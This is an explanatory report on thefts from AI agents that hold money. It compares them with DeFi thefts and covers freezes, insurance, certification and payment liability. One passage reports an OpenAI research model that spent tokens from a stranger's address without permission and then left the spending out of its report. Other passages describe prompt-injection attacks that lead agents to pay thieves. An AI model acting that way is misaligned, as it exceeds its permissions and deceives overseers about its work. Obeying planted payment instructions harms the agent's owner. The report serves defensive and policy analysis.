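The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle froze more than $1.5 billion and $800 million respectively on the day of the theft, according to *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (Huamani, 2026). By 3 November Binance put the total frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss.

Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reported on an FBI statement of 12 November. Stone's *Binance Hack Money* (2026) more cautiously describes court approval to "seize or restrain" that amount. The $1.2 billion was part of the money already frozen, but nothing had been returned to Binance by 16 November. On 2 December, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million, about 0.4% of the loss, as the first major recovery.

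Binance says it has replaced all the stolen assets from its own funds, so its customers should not bear the loss. The FBI blames a North Korean group for the theft, an accusation North Korea denies.

### When there is no attacker

Some losses that people describe as thefts from agents are accidents. In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own account on X, gave away a large block of tokens after a stranger asked it for a small sum. This seems to be the mistaken $450,000 tip that Marino and Juels describe. The recipient probably could not have sold that many tokens for the full $450,000.

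The stranger's story may have been untrue, which could explain why the agent gave something but not why it gave so much. Whether the agent was deceived or simply mistaken matters less to the owner than it would to a court, because a limit on each payment would have prevented most of the loss in either case.

An agent can also take money that isn't its owner's. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that OpenAI asked to update a trading app and run it on a test version of Ethereum. The model needed test tokens to pay network fees, but it had no funded wallet or permission to spend from one. After failing to get free tokens, it checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public. It found an address with enough tokens and used them.

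According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered what had happened three months later, while auditing earlier runs.

The incident exposes a gap in defences designed for profit-seeking attacks, because a spending limit on an agent's own wallet does not stop it from using someone else's. It is not evidence about such attacks themselves, since the amount was trivial and no outsider had manipulated the model. OpenAI has responded by preventing models from connecting to the internet during similar tests and expanding its monitoring.

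### What the reports can show

One confirmed incident shows that a kind of theft is possible. To estimate how common it is, we would need to know how many agents hold money and how many attempts are made to rob them, and nobody publishes either number. Zscaler counted websites and tested models but did not report how many agents visited the sites. Freysa is the only case with a full count of attempts, but it was a contest.

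Many thefts may also go unreported. The owner of a DeFi protocol would almost certainly notice an empty contract, but a payment that an agent makes after a prompt injection looks like any other because the agent authorizes it in the usual way. The public can see a blockchain transfer but not the reason for it, and cannot see card payments at all. An owner may never notice a $3 loss, and a company may prefer not to disclose a much larger one.

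The known cases are probably unrepresentative. AIXBT, Lobstar Wilde and Grok all have public accounts on X, where people could watch the strange payments happen, while a purchasing agent inside a company has no such audience. Publicity can also make money for people who hold a token connected with an agent, which gives them a reason to exaggerate or even stage an incident. There is no evidence that anyone staged these incidents, but reports involving such tokens deserve more checking than reports of ordinary payment errors.

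Databases of AI incidents can introduce errors. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a monitor that uses AI to write its summaries, says that the two campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report contains no confirmed loss. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) covers the same research more carefully and makes clear that the payments by AI models came from Zscaler's own tests. Counting database entries as thefts would therefore record an attempted theft as a completed one.

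The confirmed thefts from Grok's wallet and AIXBT total roughly $280,000, about what thieves took from DeFi protocols every hour and a half in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence about which is safer, because agents hold much less money. The reports are more useful for understanding what makes thefts possible. Grok's wallet lost 3 billion tokens in a single transfer to a new recipient, and a limit on either the amount or the recipient could have stopped it.

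## Forecasts for AI agents, and which defences could carry over

Thieves have robbed too few AI agents for anyone to forecast losses from those cases alone, but the DeFi record suggests five predictions about which agents thieves will target and what pattern the losses will follow.

All five predictions depend on agents holding much more money than they do now. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, cites a projection that agents will handle trillions of dollars in transactions by 2030. Hodge's highest estimate of what agents spend through x402 is $11,000 a month, or about $132,000 a year. Even $1 trillion would be more than seven million times as much. Agents also make card purchases, which narrow that gap by an unknown amount. If growth falls far short of the projection, there may be too little to steal to test the predictions.

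### Five predictions

#### A few large thefts will cause most of the losses

The eight largest of the 218 thefts in Beyer's record caused just over half of the losses. With AI agents, a few thefts from wallet providers, or from companies whose agents have broad access, could similarly cause greater total losses than a great many automated thefts of a few dollars each.

Mao and colleagues instead argue that the most damaging campaigns against agents often work gradually, for example through a price feed that is always slightly wrong or a counterparty that gets slightly better terms in every negotiation. No single transaction looks suspicious. They base this partly on scenarios they constructed, so it is stronger evidence that such attacks are possible than that they have happened.

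The disagreement depends partly on what counts as one theft. If an attacker takes $50 from each of 10,000 agents, the owners suffer 10,000 small losses, but an investigator could record a single theft of $500,000. If each campaign counts as one theft, the prediction would be wrong if the costliest 5% of at least 100 campaigns caused less than a quarter of the losses. There are far too few known cases for this test, and their total losses depend almost entirely on whether the Binance theft counts as a theft from an agent.

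#### Thieves will often go around the model

Stolen keys and deceived people accounted for about 44% of the losses in Beyer's data, so thieves may attack an agent's credentials, permissions or human staff instead of its model wherever these are easier targets. But the model could be the easiest target, because planting text takes little effort and an attacker can try again after each failure, whereas a thief who approaches employees may alert the company.

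Most of the reported cases fit the prediction. AIXBT's attacker used the agent's control panel, and Binance's attackers took over staff computers. Checking an agent's identity doesn't remove the problem. In *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment*, Hinton (2026) reports that a stolen digital credential can still fool the agent verification product sold by Shufti, an identity verification company.

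A fair test of the prediction needs a narrow definition of a permission failure, because every agent that an attacker persuades to pay had permission to pay. Investigators could count only cases in which the attacker gained access or expanded what the agent was allowed to do. The prediction would be wrong if most of the money stolen from agents was taken using only planted text, with the agents using permissions their owners had meant to give them.

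#### Shared models and software will cause simultaneous losses

One rounding fault in Balancer's shared code let thieves rob pools on nine blockchains. Many agents also depend on the same few models and frameworks. Mao and colleagues describe a flaw in the launch process of Virtuals, a platform for creating agents, that could have affected every agent launched that way.

They also warn that agents built on similar models may react alike to the same false news and all buy or sell at once. Each trade could be within its owner's limits, so limits on individual agents would not prevent the combined loss.

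The main reason to doubt that one attack will work on many agents is that agents using the same model still differ in their instructions, tools and limits, so a text that deceives one may fail on another. In tests, the strongest attacks from the public competition often worked on other models, but those from the simulated bank transferred less well. A developer can also update a model for all its users at once, while the owners of many smart contracts cannot change their code. However, a bad update could give every agent using that model the same new weakness on the same day.

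No one has yet confirmed a case of thieves robbing many agents at once through a shared weakness. If attackers exploit ten separate flaws in widely used models or frameworks over the next few years, and each flaw costs only a handful of owners money before someone fixes it, shared software is a smaller danger than the Balancer theft suggests.

#### Thieves will target irreversible payments first

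DeFi thieves benefit because no bank can reverse a blockchain transfer. But DeFi has no reversible payments to compare with, so its thefts are weak evidence that reversibility would deter attacks on agents. The economic argument is stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time, and that the thief doesn't fear punishment. A thief who can cash out 60% of stolen cryptocurrency breaks even when an agent has about $33 at risk. If card refunds and blocked payments leave the thief with only 15%, the break-even amount rises to about $133.

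However, a refund deters thieves only if the money comes back from them. The law firm Goodwin points out in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that when a customer disputes a credit card purchase, the merchant in practice bears the loss. A thief who gets an agent to buy goods from an honest shop may therefore keep the goods while the shop pays for the refund. Cards may also give thieves many more agents to attack.

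Both confirmed thefts, from AIXBT and Grok's wallet, involved cryptocurrency, but outsiders can see cryptocurrency payments and not card payments. The $3 licence scam accepted cards as well as ether. Card networks could test the prediction by publishing how much thieves take from card-using agents, before refunds, per dollar the agents spend. The prediction would be wrong if that rate were higher than the rate for agents' crypto wallets over the same period.

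#### Small balances will become targets

As automated search has become cheaper, thieves have begun to look for smart-contract flaws worth only a few hundred dollars. They could start to target agents for similarly small sums, but finding a weakness is only part of the cost of robbing an agent. The thief also has to get an agent that can make payments to read a particular text, and better models may not make that much cheaper. Fear of punishment also limits how far the smallest sum worth stealing can fall, however cheap the attack becomes.

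The $3 scam is the best evidence that thieves are interested in small sums, though it was probably aimed mainly at people. Theft reports will be a poor test of the prediction, because owners may not notice or report small losses. Researchers could instead run decoy agents that hold $10, $100 or $1,000 and have the same known weakness. If attack costs kept falling for two years and thieves still ignored the smaller decoys, the prediction would have failed. Decoys would also record failed attempts, which lists of thefts leave out.

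### Where the comparison is weak

Marino and Juels argued in July 2025 that giving agents cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates new kinds of AI harm, and they named three. "Autonomy" means nobody may be able to stop or reverse what an agent does on a blockchain. "Anonymity" means nobody may be able to trace the activity to a particular agent. "Automaticity" means a smart contract can pay strangers automatically when they meet its conditions, so a harmful agent could recruit helpers who have no reason to trust it.

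Marino and Juels are mainly concerned with harm that agents do to others, but the first two properties also help someone who robs an agent. They acknowledge exceptions, such as stablecoin freezes, and note that Ethereum's operators have undone transactions at least once. These exceptions would lessen the harms, and several of the paper's proposed defences build on them. For example, stablecoin issuers could require proof that a person approved an unusual payment.

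Marino and Juels also consider the objection that these are familiar blockchain harms carried out by a new kind of user. They reply that agents can operate in large numbers, make mistakes and pursue goals nobody intended. If the objection is right, the record of DeFi thefts should be a good guide to attacks on agents, but it is a worse guide than it looks if they are right that the combination of agents and blockchains is new.

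DeFi protocols also pool money, unlike most agents. A lending protocol may hold a billion dollars in a few contracts, while a million agents might hold the same amount in separate wallets with separate limits. Wallet providers are more like DeFi protocols, especially if one flaw or one set of keys can give an attacker access to every wallet.

The biggest limitation of the DeFi record may be that it covers thefts, while many of an agent's losses may involve no thief. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes three example claims from the insurer Cowbell. In one, an agent misreads approval records and pays some suppliers twice. In another, an agent that quotes prices gets stuck in a loop, sends customers wrong quotes and runs up charges. In the third, an agent files tax returns using outdated rates. None involves an attacker. These are examples for selling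 a policy, not data on claims, but they suggest that Cowbell expects ordinary mistakes to matter to its customers.

### Which DeFi defences grew with the money at stake

A defence scales if it stays useful as the amount at stake grows. The same four tests apply to each of the main DeFi institutions:

| Institution | Coverage | Payment relative to funds at risk | Speed | Evidence of fewer losses |
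|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 46% of protocols before launch, in the largest sample | A fee agreed in advance, whatever thieves could take | Usually weeks, before launch | Conflicting |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that a programme agrees to pay for | 10% by custom, but 1.4% or less in three documented cases | Same-day fix in the best case | Higher pay brought Google more reports; effect on thefts unknown |
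| Negotiated returns | At most about 9% of all money lost up to September 2023 | The thief often keeps about 10%, sometimes far more | Usually days or weeks | None; deals may encourage theft |
| Rescues | 33 protocols with over $60 billion under Safe Harbor | 10% of the money saved, usually up to $1 million | During the attack | $77.7 million saved since April 2022 |
| Freezes | Some stablecoins and at least 16 of 166 blockchains | No reward needed | Hours to days | Held about 73% of the Cetus loss and 45% of the Binance loss |
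| Insurance | Only the causes that a policy names | Up to the policy's limit | After the loss | Spreads losses; reduces them only if insurers require precautions |

Freezes scaled best with the size of the theft, because freezing $1 billion takes an issuer little more work than freezing $1 million. A freeze works only if the thief has not yet exchanged the money.

Audits became common, but their price is not directly tied to the amount of money at stake. Bounties grow in proportion to the funds at risk only up to a cap, while the payment a thief negotiates for returning stolen funds keeps growing with the size of the theft. Safe Harbor covers far more money than rescuers have saved. Insurance scales badly when many customers share the same code.

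There is no strong evidence that any of the six defences made thefts rarer. The evidence is best for a technical change, the spread of price oracles that are harder to manipulate.

### What exists for agents in late 2026

Freezing stolen funds should carry over most directly, since nearly all x402 payments use USDC, whose issuer can freeze tokens. But Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. Negotiating the return of stolen funds also requires no new institution, and the attacker who robbed Grok's wallet has already returned about 80% of the money.

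Rescues are harder to adapt. A wallet provider could offer white hats terms like those in the Security Alliance's Safe Harbor agreement for rescues that exploit flaws in its smart contracts. But to rescue money from an agent that has been deceived by planted text, a white hat would have to deceive the agent too, and that might not work. It is still unclear who would pay bounties for hijacked agents in proportion to the money at risk.

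#### Certification

The closest equivalent of an audit is AIUC-1, a certificate from AIUC, a San Francisco company that also insures AI agents. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk, because the insurer tracks what goes wrong and can require customers to take precautions.

The voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to get an insurance policy based on the certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The certification process runs more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including prompt injections. An agent that passed 5,000 independent and representative tests without a failure would probably have a true failure rate below 0.06%. At that rate, an automated attacker who made 10,000 attempts would still succeed about six times. The real rate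 could be much higher if thieves used only their best attacks.

AIUC both certifies and insures, so its incentives conflict. An easy test could attract more customers, but it would also lead to more claims. AIUC has less reason to avoid those claims if other insurers carry most of the risk. ElevenLabs' agents mainly handle customer support, so their record may also be weak evidence about agents with wallets. Comparing losses at certified and uncertified companies would help only if researchers could deal with the selection problem that makes audits hard to judge.

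#### Insurance

Insurance for AI agents is already on sale. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that can cover money lost directly because someone manipulates an agent, the agent acts without approval or controls fail. It can also cover customers' claims and the cost of investigating the incident. Cowbell assesses how well a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what rules govern their use. If safer businesses pay less, the policy could give owners a reason to limit what an agent can spend.

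Many businesses have to rely on older policies that don't mention agents. According to an AIUC report covered in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, this "silent" exposure is mainly in cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology policies. Insurers may owe money for risks they never priced, and customers can't be sure of being paid. A standard form introduced in January 2026 lets insurers exclude some harms caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion applies to injury, property damage and advertising claims, so it matters little for theft.

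Cyber policies are more relevant. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. Most cyber policies are written for security events such as unauthorized access. If an agent pays an attacker using access its owner deliberately gave it, that may not count as such an event. The article adds that insurers have little claims data for setting prices.

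Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model contributes to losses at many companies. Such exclusions would protect insurers from the simultaneous losses described in the third prediction, but would leave customers without cover for those events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on data, standards and models of catastrophic losses.

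Even limits of that size may not cover the worst cases. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites AIUC's estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, nearly seven times the size of the 2025 cyber insurance market. The estimate is for AI catastrophes in general, not for theft from agents, and AIUC benefits if companies worry about such losses.

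#### Who pays when someone deceives an agent

No law now in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom was written for purchases by agents, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Chargeflow sells merchants help with payment disputes. Existing rules mostly ask whether the customer authorized the payment:

| Rule | Payments covered | Test or allocation of responsibility |
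|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | US debit cards and electronic bank transfers | A customer who gives someone a card or code is liable for that person's transfers, even beyond agreed limits, until the customer tells the bank to stop |
| Regulation Z | US credit cards | A payment is authorized if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Payment Services Regulations 2017 | UK payments | A payment is authorized if the customer consented in the agreed way; the provider usually bears unauthorized losses |
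| Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 | Visa payments through agent platforms | The cardholder is responsible for the actions of the agent's provider |

Whether Regulation E treats an AI agent's transfer as authorized depends largely on whether the agent counts as "someone" under the rule. Goodwin writes on Mondaq that the law presumes a transfer is authorized if the customer supplied credentials so that an agent could pay, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. Chargeflow treats the question as open because American regulators have not applied the test to AI.

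Suppose planted text makes an agent send $4,000 from its owner's bank account. If the transfer counts as unauthorized and the owner reports it within two business days, the owner loses at most $50. If it counts as authorized, the owner could lose all $4,000. The bank could argue that the agent made the payment with the owner's permission, and the owner could argue that the attacker made it.

A spending limit does not settle this argument. Shufti's head of product development gave Hinton the example of an agent that has a $5,000 limit and sends $4,000 its owner never meant to send. The payment passes every technical check and still causes a loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) adds that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Signed mandates like AP2's could supply some of that missing information.

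Cardholders keep their existing dispute rights under Visa's new rule, which seems to place the risk on them but adds no dispute procedure. For example, a customer who never receives a product can still complain. If the case is treated as fraud, the loss may instead fall on the bank that issued the card. The payment processor Worldpay says this bank generally carries the fraud risk when an agent has identified itself correctly. The cardholder, the merchant or the bank could end up paying, depending on how they classify the same deception.

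American Express is a partial exception, because it has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, TechRound reports. Customers therefore know who will pay for a mistake, but a purchase that an attacker caused may not count as one. A promise that clearly covered deception would also give the company a strong reason to prevent it. Mao and colleagues argue that when responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the framework's developer, the tool provider and the owner, none of them has enough reason to invest in security.

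Some companies avoid the problem by keeping a person involved. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Users have to approve each payment with a check such as Face ID, so the product is not yet an asset-holding agent as defined here. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases, which would make liability a more urgent question.

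The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask before every purchase, some purchases or none. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But the proposal is not yet law, and its rules for agents exclude financial services, so agents that trade or lend may fall outside them. The UK Treasury asked whether its payment rules need to change, but had not published its response by mid-November.

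#### A record of losses

Blockchains provide a record of DeFi thefts, but they can't provide one for thefts from agents on their own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers collect data on incidents and cites the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied malpractice claims to learn what had harmed patients. Insurers could do the same for agents without naming the victims. Their data would still exclude losses that nobody insured or noticed.

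Researchers need to know how many payments agents make to turn a list of thefts into a rate, and payment networks could supply that number. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is considering a label for agents' transactions, and Mastercard is testing a score that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a payment. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. The networks designed these tools to build trust and manage risk, but they could also use them to publish how many payments agents make, how many of those payments customers dispute and how much money victims lose.
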